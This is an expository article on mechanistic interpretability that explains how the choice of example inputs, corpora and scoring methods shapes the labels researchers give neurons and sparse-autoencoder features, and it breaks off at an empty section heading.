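# How the choice of example inputs shapes what researchers believe a feature means

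## How example inputs become a label

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those numbers and the computations that produce them. One of its most common tasks is to describe in a few words what a single internal quantity responds to, such as mentions of a bridge or verbs in the past tense. Researchers usually run the network on a large body of text or images, collect some inputs on which the quantity is high, and look for what those inputs have in common. They seldom work out the description from the network's weights.

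A feature's label is a short statement of what it means, based on example inputs, called exemplars, drawn from a corpus of text or images. A corpus can hold millions of candidate inputs, but the person or language model that writes the label usually sees a few dozen at most. Somebody has to choose these exemplars, and different choices can produce different labels for the same feature.

### What counts as a feature

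Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat any single number a network computes from its input as something a researcher might label. Such a number is a feature, and its value on a particular input is its activation.

The simplest feature is a neuron. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer turns each token's vector of numbers into a new vector. A neuron is one entry in an intermediate vector inside a layer, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count it as firing when that entry is positive. Many image networks have channels instead. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, producing a map of activations. Researchers often reduce this map to one number per image by taking the mean or the maximum. A direction is a weighted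 sum of many neurons in a layer. Another common feature is an output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that represents a model's internal activations using a few active features out of many thousands.

SAEs became popular because neurons are hard to label. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so no short label covers them. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,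 2026) still classes this as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need.

Researchers often use "feature" in a narrower sense than the one above. Barez and colleagues, for instance, use it only for a structure that corresponds to a concept and causally affects what the model does. In the wider sense above, a feature need not mean anything.

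### Why an SAE feature is zero on almost every input

An SAE takes in the vector x that the model computes for one token at one point in the network. Its first half, the encoder, computes a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, each from a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from a fixed vector b and a set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by the activation of its feature:

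x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small, on average, over billions of tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows with every activation, weighted by the constant λ.

The zeros have two causes. The encoder replaces every negative sum with zero, so a feature can be exactly off. And because each nonzero activation adds to the penalty, training leaves a feature on only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features on average were active on a given token. For the largest SAE, that is fewer than one feature in 100,000.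 *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser figure for SAEs in general, with typically under 1% of the features nonzero on any input.

Over a whole corpus, an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, with a few bursts of nonzero values. Bricken and colleagues call the share of tokens on which a feature is nonzero its density. Of the 4,096 features in the SAE they studied most closely, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

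A feature's activations also differ in strength, and the subject of the inputs can change with that strength. One feature that Templeton and colleagues describe fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A researcher who reads only the strongest examples will label the feature "the Golden Gate Bridge", which fits those examples but leaves out the weaker ones.

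### From activations to a label

For language models, people did most of this work by hand until 2023. That year, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automatic version, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Despite these poor results, researchers went on to apply the procedure to SAE features. The language model that writes the label from exemplars is called the explainer, and the language model that tests the label on other inputs is called the scorer.

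In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) began by running the models under study over 10 million tokens from a public text collection, 256 tokens at a time, and recording the activations of every SAE feature. Even with that much text, 15% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features per layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

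For each remaining feature, they then picked 40 exemplars, each a stretch of 32 tokens with the activating token anywhere inside it. The choice of length also matters, because a feature that depends on something said a page earlier will look arbitrary in such a short window.

Paulo and colleagues gave the exemplars to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The prompt included a worked example with the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", followed by the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." It asked for one concise pattern, forbade lists of alternatives, and told the explainer that it need not mention uninformative exemplars. These instructions are sensible, but they make it easy for the explainer to ignore a minority of exemplars that do not fit the rest.

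For a feature that fires in phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", the explainer wrote in one sentence that the feature responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. At this stage the label is a guess based on 40 cases. To test it, Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer 200 other contexts: 100 that activate the feature, with ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not.

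A person can take the explainer's place. One of Bricken's co-authors interpreted 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, then rated how well the examples in each band of activation strength fit his interpretation. Doing this by hand is slow, whereas Paulo and colleagues estimate that automatic labels cost about $200 per million features.

### Exemplars enter twice

Researchers use exemplars twice, once to write the label and once to test it, and they need not choose them by the same rule both times. For one of their explainers, Kim and colleagues draw 20 exemplars per feature, five from each of four bands of activation strength, and test on activating contexts mixed with randomly chosen silent ones. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a method for a model that handles both images and text. It uses at most five exemplars, all from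 the strongest activations, to write the label, and held-out positives and random negatives to test it. The public site Neuronpedia stores many labels along with the items used to test them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined such items for an SAE on GPT-2 small and found 20 activating windows of 17 tokens, most of them centered on the strongest activation, and five silent windows.

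Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the test inputs be different from those that produced the label. Otherwise, a label can score well by fitting coincidental patterns in the exemplars. But a separate test set can still be unrepresentative. If a researcher writes a label from the 20 contexts that activate the feature most strongly and tests it on the next 20, the sets don't overlap, but neither contains a weak activation.

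### Too broad and too narrow

A label can be wrong in two directions, and Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both with a toy case. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires on the first three and on nothing else. Two quantities measure how well a label describes it:

- Recall is the share of the inputs activating the feature that the label fits.
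- Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the feature.

| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 1 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1/2 |

The label "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron, but it is too narrow because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" has perfect recall because it fits all three activating images, but it is too broad because it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not activate the neuron. Only "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall. A researcher needs both measures to identify it as the best label, since "animal" matches it on recall and "dog" matches it on precision.

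Recall and precision both depend on which images are in the test. Without the cat, "dog" has a recall of 1. If three photographs of cars replace the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" has a precision of 1. Neither change affects the neuron. A test made up only of activating inputs measures recall but not precision. This was long the usual test in computer vision, where researchers showed people the images that activated a neuron most and asked whether the label fitted them.

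### Three ways to score a label

Most language-model studies score labels by simulation, detection or fuzzing.

In simulation, the scorer reads the label and a text and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all the test texts.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and a set of unmarked contexts, some of which activate the feature. For each context, it decides whether the label fits anything in the text. The score is the accuracy of those decisions, often computed separately for activating and non-activating contexts and then averaged.

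Fuzzing marks some tokens in each context, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some contexts the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in the rest they are on other tokens. The score is again the scorer's accuracy.

Simulation came first, but it is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as substitutes that cost at most a fifth as much. They also argued that because an SAE feature is nearly always zero, predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting its exact activation.

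The three scores can differ for the same label. One feature in their study activates on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…", and the explainer labeled it as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked word, "is", fit the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, which is below chance, because linking verbs appear in many kinds of sentences and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Agreement between scores doesn't prove that a label is good either, since several commonly used metrics fail basic sanity checks.

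### An invented feature with two meanings

Nobody knows the right label for a real feature in advance, so it is hard to see how a selection rule has affected the label. The following example therefore uses an invented feature with invented numbers.

A hypothetical feature fires on 1,000 contexts in a corpus, 100 of kind A and 900 of kind B. Its mean activation is 10 on A contexts and 6 on B contexts, and the activations for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The feature fires on every A and B context and nothing else, so the correct label is "A or B". Someone has to pick 20 exemplars.

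Suppose researchers take the 20 contexts with the strongest activations. All 20 will be A, with activations above roughly 10.8, because the strongest of the 900 B contexts reaches only about 9.2. The examples look consistent, and nothing in them shows that nine-tenths of the feature's activity occurs on B.

A random sample of 20 contexts contains two A contexts on average. Each draw has a 90% chance of being B, so the chance of drawing no A contexts is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Across thousands of such features, roughly one in eight samples would include no examples of the feature's strongest meaning.

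Stratified sampling draws a fixed number of contexts from each band of activation strength. One version ranks the 1,000 contexts by activation, cuts the ranking into tenths, and draws two from each. The top tenth contains about 94 A contexts and 6 B contexts, so only about three samples in 1,000 miss A entirely. The average number of A exemplars is still about two, as in the random draw, but the number now varies little from sample to sample. The result depends on how the bands are cut. If the ten bands have equal width between zero and the maximum activation, the top three contain almost nothing but A, and A supplies about six of the 20 exemplars.

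Finally, suppose the model's output depends ten times more on this feature in B contexts than in A contexts. Relevance is an estimate of how much an activation contributed to the output, and here we can calculate it as the activation times that dependence. A typical A context then has a relevance of 10, and a typical B context has a relevance of 60. The 20 most relevant contexts are all B contexts.

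| Rule for picking 20 exemplars | What they contain | Likely label | Recall of that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation | 20 A | "A" | 10% |
| Random | About 2 A and 18 B; no A in 12% of draws | "A or B", sometimes "B" | 100% or 90% |
| Two from each tenth of the ranking | About 2 A and 18 B; almost never without A | "A or B" | 100% |
| Highest relevance | 20 B | "B" | 90% |

All of these labels have a precision of 100%, because the feature fires on every input they describe. The "likely label" column assumes an attentive explainer. An explainer that treats two odd exemplars out of 20 as noise will write "B" even after a random or stratified draw.

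The choice of test inputs then determines whether a test reveals that a label is incomplete. A scorer that applies the label "A" without mistakes gets 100% on a detection test that uses strongly activating contexts and random silent ones. If the activating contexts are drawn at random instead, the scorer recognizes only one in ten of them, so its average accuracy across activating and silent contexts falls to 55%. The label "B" gets 95% on this second test, which most researchers would accept, even though it leaves out all of the feature's strongest activations.

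A similar case occurred with a real feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The explainer wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, when given the strongest contexts. When given contexts from the whole range, it wrote a broader label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. On test contexts from the whole range, the broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. Paulo and colleagues note that such differences would not show up if the test used only the most activating contexts.

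## Labels from the inputs that activate a feature most

The label about buffers was too narrow because the explainer had seen only the contexts with the strongest activations. But this way of choosing exemplars is simple and very common. A researcher scores every input in a corpus by how strongly it activates the feature, then keeps the k highest-scoring inputs, where k is usually between five and 50.

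Scoring requires a rule, because a feature has many activations on a single input, one for each position in a picture or each token in a text. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, set out the two usual rules. If z₁, z₂, …, zₙ are the feature's activations on an input x, the score is one of these:

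sum score of x = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

maximum score of x = the largest of z₁, z₂, …, zₙ

Many studies use the mean instead of the sum. When all the inputs are the same size, the two give the same ranking.

### Sum or maximum

Suppose a channel's activation map has 49 positions. A photograph of the open sea produces an activation of 2 at every position, so the sum is 98 and the maximum is 2. A photograph of a dog produces an activation of 9 at one position and 0 everywhere else, so the sum and the maximum are both 9. The sea photograph ranks higher if researchers sort by the sum, but the dog photograph ranks higher if they sort by the maximum.

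Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, consider the mean of a feature map better for simple patterns such as textures, which spread across a picture, and the maximum better for objects, which usually occupy one place. They also describe a compromise that averages the maximums of small blocks of the map.

This advice is hard to follow because nobody knows the size of the pattern before seeing the exemplars. Achtibat and colleagues show that either rule can mislead in VGG-16, an image classifier. For one channel, ranking images by the sum gave maritime scenes, while ranking by the maximum gave mostly dogs' legs with long fur. The maximum was misleading here, because the channel contributes most to recognizing classes such as reef coral and scuba divers. For another channel, the maximum gave bow ties and neckties, while the sum gave mostly round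 shapes and orange things. Here the sum was misleading, because the channel contributes most to recognizing classes such as bow ties, neck braces and suits.

Such cases may not be typical. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a method that labels a neuron by comparing its top images with a fixed list of candidate labels. To test a label, the researchers generated pictures of what the label named and measured how strongly they activated the neuron, compared with pictures generated for the other candidates. Across five image networks, the average score was 0.542 when they ranked images by mean activation and 0.537 when they used the maximum, a difference well within the margin of error. The choice of ranking rule can therefore change a particular channel's label but makes little difference on average, at least in the final layers this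 comparison covered.

The number of exemplars, k, had a clearer effect. On ResNet networks, labels improved until k reached about 20 and then leveled off. On the older VGG networks, labels got worse as k rose if the images were ranked by maximum activation. The researchers suspect that VGG neurons are harder to interpret, so each additional image makes a neuron's meaning less clear.

### What the explainer gets to see

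Two researchers who start from the same ranking can still show the explainer different examples, for instance if only one of them removes duplicates. Large text collections contain many copies of the same license notices and newsletter footers. If a sentence that strongly activates a feature occurs 20 times, the top 20 exemplars may all be that sentence, and the label will describe only that sentence. Removing exact copies still leaves examples that are very similar. Achtibat and colleagues found that the top images from a collection of bird photographs often showed a single species. Birds of one species share so many properties that it is hard to tell which property activates the channel.

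Researchers also choose how much of each input to show. They often crop images to the receptive field of the most active position, the part of the picture that can affect the activation there. In the study by Achtibat and colleagues, the exemplars for one channel include a bird with a red spot on its head and a drill with a bright blue spark. The spot and the spark catch the eye, and the researchers admit that the uncropped images misled them too. Cropping the images and mapping the pixels that drove the activation showed that the channel responds to the stripes on the bird's breast and to fine, hair-like sparks beside the drill.

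In later layers, a receptive field can cover the entire picture, so cropping to it removes nothing. In that case, Achtibat and colleagues black out every area whose contribution to the activation is below 40% of the highest value. But tight cropping can remove context that the feature depends on, just as a short window of text can.

Researchers can also mark the active parts of an input instead of cutting the rest away. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, labeled neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They gave GPT-4o five images for one neuron, all of them indoor scenes, and it wrote "things related to indoor settings or rooms." When they gave it the same five images with every patch darkened except where the neuron was active, it wrote "things related to lamps."

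For text, Xu and colleagues list each token with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. They convert the neuron's maximum to 10 and every negative value to 0, then round the rest to whole numbers. The scale makes it easy for the explainer to identify which tokens matter most, but an activation at a few percent of the maximum looks the same as no activation.

### From image patches to GPT-4

The practice began with image networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine image patches that most strongly activated each channel they examined. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to say what a neuron's top images had in common. Instead of asking workers, Bau and colleagues used images in which people had already labeled the objects, parts and textures for *Network Dissection*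 (2017). They labeled each channel with the concept that best overlapped the areas of strongest activation. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared top images with pictures optimized to activate the same neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized this approach in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warning that a vivid picture gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is representative of the neuron. They wanted researchers to use such pictures to form hypotheses and then test them.

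OpenAI brought the method to language models in 2023. Its researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, they ranked the excerpts by the neuron's highest activation on any token and gave GPT-4 the top five, with the activations on the 0-to-10 scale that Xu and colleagues later adopted. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. The labels improved when the researchers asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise each label after seeing how the neuron responded to them, which suggests that the top five excerpts had left out relevant information.

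Another group tested these labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took a label to mean that the neuron activates on all the texts the label describes and on no others. By that standard, even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates. The group also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carried the concepts named in their labels, and found little or no effect.

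The procedure is still widely used, even though GPT-2 XL is an old model. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it a prominent approach to labeling SAE features and note that the labels on Neuronpedia come from top-activating texts. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) applies it to image networks, cropping each high-activation image to the most active region before looking for concepts. The multimodal study described earlier also gave its explainer only the strongest activations.

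Meng and colleagues argue that this procedure describes what a feature's examples have in common, not what the feature represents inside the model. They trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, without seeing any examples. In their main configuration, the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for between 52% and 81% of features, depending on the test set. But the training labels also came from Neuronpedia. If those labels omit what a feature does at weaker activations, the trained model's labels will probably omit it too, and comparing them with Neuronpedia's will not reveal the omission.

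### The case for the strongest activations

The method has lasted partly because it takes few resources. A better reason to use it is that weak activations may be mostly noise. In the online discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of Templeton and colleagues' paper, one participant suggests treating an SAE feature as off whenever it is below about half its maximum. This would leave the cases in which the model is "strongly thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge".

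Templeton and colleagues have the best-known evidence that strong activations are more specific. They took several features with easily recognized meanings and had a language model rate how well each label fitted texts at many activation strengths, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). Ratings were high for strong activations and fell as activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, a feature may respond weakly to related ideas, or the SAE may be imperfect. Only the last explanation would justify treating weak activations as noise.

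Image networks show a similar pattern. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) gave a program nine of the images that activated a neuron most strongly and had it guess which of two new images activated the neuron more. Its guesses became less accurate as the new images moved away from the extremes of the neuron's range, so the top images were a poorer guide to ordinary cases than to other extreme ones.

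Xu and colleagues wrote one set of labels from five of each neuron's top 20 samples and another from five random samples, then measured how well each set predicted the neuron's activations. For neurons that respond to text, the labels from top samples scored 0.24 and those from random samples scored 0.15. For neurons that respond to images, the scores were 0.16 and 0.14. But the experiment favored the top samples, because the test inputs also came from the top 20, and many of the random samples, which came from the entire dataset, may barely have activated the neuron. The result supports using strong activations to predict other strong activations, but it provides little evidence about weaker ones.

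Another argument is that strong activations have a larger effect on the model. For SAE features, this follows from the decoder equation, in which doubling an activation doubles the feature's contribution to the reconstruction. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude's answers also turned to the bridge. This shows that the feature's direction is related to the bridge, but it provides little evidence about the feature's effect at the levels it reaches on ordinary text.

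The argument from size also applies to only one activation at a time, and weak activations can be far more numerous. For the invented feature in the previous section, the activations add up to 1,000 on A contexts and 5,400 on B contexts, which activate the feature less strongly but are more common. A researcher who wants to know what the feature contributes over the whole corpus should care more about B, although the 20 strongest contexts are all A. A strong activation does not guarantee a large effect on the output either. For one strongly activating neuron in an image network, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.55 between its activation and its relevance to the network's answer.

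The evidence supports using the strongest inputs to make a first guess at what a feature means. A label based on them will often fit other strong activations, but it may not describe the feature as a whole.

### What the strongest inputs leave out

The top k examples leave out a feature's weaker activations, which can make up most of its activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own ratings class the bridge as irrelevant to the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its author compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports an image neuron labeled "field" that activates on 94% of pictures of fields but also on 75% of other pictures, which someone who saw only pictures of fields would have no reason to suspect.

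The omission matters most to researchers who want to trace how one feature affects another. A participant in the same online discussion imagines a feature that adds the Golden Gate Bridge feature to a feature for positive sentiment. Someone who knows only what strong bridge activations mean can explain the new feature when the bridge feature is high, but not when the bridge and sentiment features are both low.

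Negative activations never reach the top of the ranking either, so half of a neuron's range can go unlabeled. SAE features of the kind described earlier have no negative activations, but many neurons and directions do. SemanticLens addresses this problem in vision transformers, a type of image network in which some neurons can have positive or negative activations. It counts each such neuron as two features, and collects the highest activations for one and the lowest for the other.

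Finally, the ranking can include only what the corpus contains. A pattern that occurs in one excerpt per million has about a 6% chance of appearing at all among the 60,000 excerpts that OpenAI used. If the pattern is absent, the procedure still returns five excerpts, and GPT-4 writes a label for them. Even common patterns can give a false impression. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron could seem to mean different things in different corpora.

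A larger corpus is more likely to contain rare inputs, but a fixed number of top examples then covers a smaller share of the contexts that activate a feature. If a feature fires on 1,000 contexts, the top 20 are the strongest 2%. In a similar corpus 100 times as large, the feature fires on about 100,000 contexts, and the top 20 are the strongest 0.02%. As the corpus grows, the top examples become more extreme and less typical of the inputs that activate the feature.

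## Different corpora, different meanings

Changing the corpus can completely change a feature's label, even when researchers keep the ranking rule and the number of exemplars the same. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

The Quora questions that most activated one neuron in BERT were about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" or Tears for Fears' "Mad World". In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new stadium in June 2006 or an air battle in September 1940. In online novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who used only one of these corpora could have labeled the neuron confidently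 and had no reason to doubt the label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, meaning that the example inputs show a clear pattern that does not hold for the feature in general.

### How often the illusion occurs

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT places a marker in front of each sentence, and its final layer computes 768 numbers for that marker, which can serve as a summary of the sentence. The researchers treated each number as one neuron's activation. Because a sentence has only one activation per neuron, they did not have to choose between a sum and a maximum.

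The researchers prepared three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a direction with random weights on all 768 neurons, and ten random sentences. Two annotators examined each set and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had picked them.

| Ten sentences shown | Number examined | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
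|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. When annotators saw a pattern, it covered an average of about 6.8 of a neuron's ten top sentences, compared with 5.1 of ten random sentences. But the pattern usually changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The patterns annotators noted included nested quotation marks and relationship advice on Quora, and flirtation and sentences in Spanish in the novels.

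The samples are small, especially within a single corpus. On the novels, for example, both annotators saw a pattern for only three of six neurons. The difference between top-ranked and random sentences is too large for sample size to explain, but the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

### Why each corpus produces its own pattern

Each sentence is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where similar sentences are close together, but a two-dimensional map is enough to show the problem. A neuron corresponds to a direction on the map, such as east, and a sentence's activation is how far east it lies.

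Suppose activation increases toward the east, and the Quora questions occupy a region in the north while the Wikipedia passages occupy one in the south. The questions with the highest activations are then at the eastern edge of the northern region, where the questions about songs are, and the passages with the highest activations are at the eastern edge of the southern region, where the dated events are. The song questions and the dated events can be equally far east and still be a long way from each other.

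Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the illusion. One is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only BERT's vector for it. But when the researchers compared the top-ten activations for pairs of corpora, the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In those cases, a neuron can be about as active on one corpus's pattern as on another's.

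Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. The researchers' explanation is that neighboring sentences resemble each other. If the ten sentences at the eastern edge of a region are close together, they will have something in common, whatever the neuron does.

To test this, they compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbors in the full space. The more the two distributions overlap, the more the top ten look like a single neighborhood. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both values are low. The test therefore supports the idea that the patterns come partly from resemblance between neighbors, but it doesn't show that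 this is their main source.

A few odd sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. Among the Quora questions, the 1% farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and even the most distant 10%.

The third proposed cause is annotator error. Of the six annotators, one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6. The annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, but this cannot explain the gap between 80% and 14%, because they did not know which sentences were top-ranked.

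### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might arrange a concept such as mathematics on this map:

- With a global concept, sentences about mathematics become more common as one travels east, from any starting point.
- With a dataset-level concept, they become more common toward the east only within the region of one corpus.
- With a local concept, they form a cluster somewhere on the map, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

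Any of the three can make the top ten sentences in a corpus all about mathematics, so a researcher cannot tell from those sentences which one they have found. A label such as "mathematics" is a good general description only in the global case.

To tell them apart, the researchers looked at the whole range of activations. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into fifths, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. A token whose frequency steadily rises or falls across the fifths suggests that the neuron's direction is related to it. Five different frequencies can occur in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of those rise or fall throughout, so the probability of a steady trend by chance is 2/120, or about 1.7%.

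Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of token-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, since the probability of a trend in four independent corpora would be (1/60)⁴, less than one in ten million. BERT therefore does have some global directions, but a trend found in one corpus had only about a 7% chance of appearing in all four. The tokens with the most steady trends were mostly quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", rather than words tied to a concept like "the meaning of songs".

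### The same problem with images

The labels given to neurons in image networks also depend on the corpus. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene-classification network, once with the annotated image dataset ADE20K and once with another called Pascal.

ADE20K and Pascal produced very different labels for 60 of the 123 neurons. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. For other neurons the difference was harmless, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

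Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether neurons like 239 are polysemantic, which would mean that 239 responds to both pool tables and horses. They scored each label on the other collection, and the score usually fell below the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires for a match. They suspect instead that the labels differ because the collections do. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K's. The winning labels also often fitted poorly. "Pool table" scored 0.069 out of 1, so it may only have been the best of the available labels.

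### Why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons

In the BERT experiment, annotators saw patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. This is less surprising because similar sentences tend to be close together in BERT's embedding space, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Choosing a different direction only changes which group of similar sentences ranks highest.

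Coherence among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a special unit in BERT's computation. The patterns may still reflect the model, because BERT's training shaped a space in which similar sentences lie together, and even a random direction crosses that space. To find out how much of the coherence comes from training, researchers need to test an untrained network.

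### Good labels for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with SAE features. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They studied the trained models, versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and the Pythia models as they were before training.

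They trained SAEs on every version, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which matches an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. So in many settings, but not all, the scores don't separate trained networks from random ones.

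In a further control that helps explain the result, Heap and colleagues gave every token in the trained model a new random vector each time it appeared, so the word "river" never had the same vector twice. Scores then dropped almost to chance. A random network, by contrast, receives the same vector for "river" every time, and some trace of that vector survives the random layers. An SAE can turn the trace into a feature that fires only on "river". The exemplars for such a feature are coherent, and the label "the word river" is true.

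Most features of the random networks do seem to be this simple. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, so features kept firing on one token or a handful. The label scores did not reflect this difference because a label for a single word is at least as easy to test as one for an abstract idea, and probably easier.

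*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a different search for features, which found almost nothing in random networks. In randomly initialized versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, the search returned no features from 200 attempts each. In Mistral 7B it returned one, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". This does not necessarily contradict Heap and colleagues. The search looked for groups of words with related meanings, and there is no reason to expect a random network to place "happy" near "glad", even if it keeps each word distinct.

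Even in a trained network, a plausible label does not show that a feature would reappear if researchers trained the SAE again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They checked how often a feature from one SAE had a close match in the others. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. Labels in the smaller group often described surface details, with 38.9% mentioning a substring, compared with 11.3% of labels for the recurring features. Removing features from the smaller group also changed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the recurring ones.

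*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher applies the whole labeling procedure to B randomized copies of the network and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomized copies scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 copies reaches the real network's score, p is 0.01. If half of them reach it, the score is no evidence that the procedure found anything the network learned.

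### SAEs with random parts

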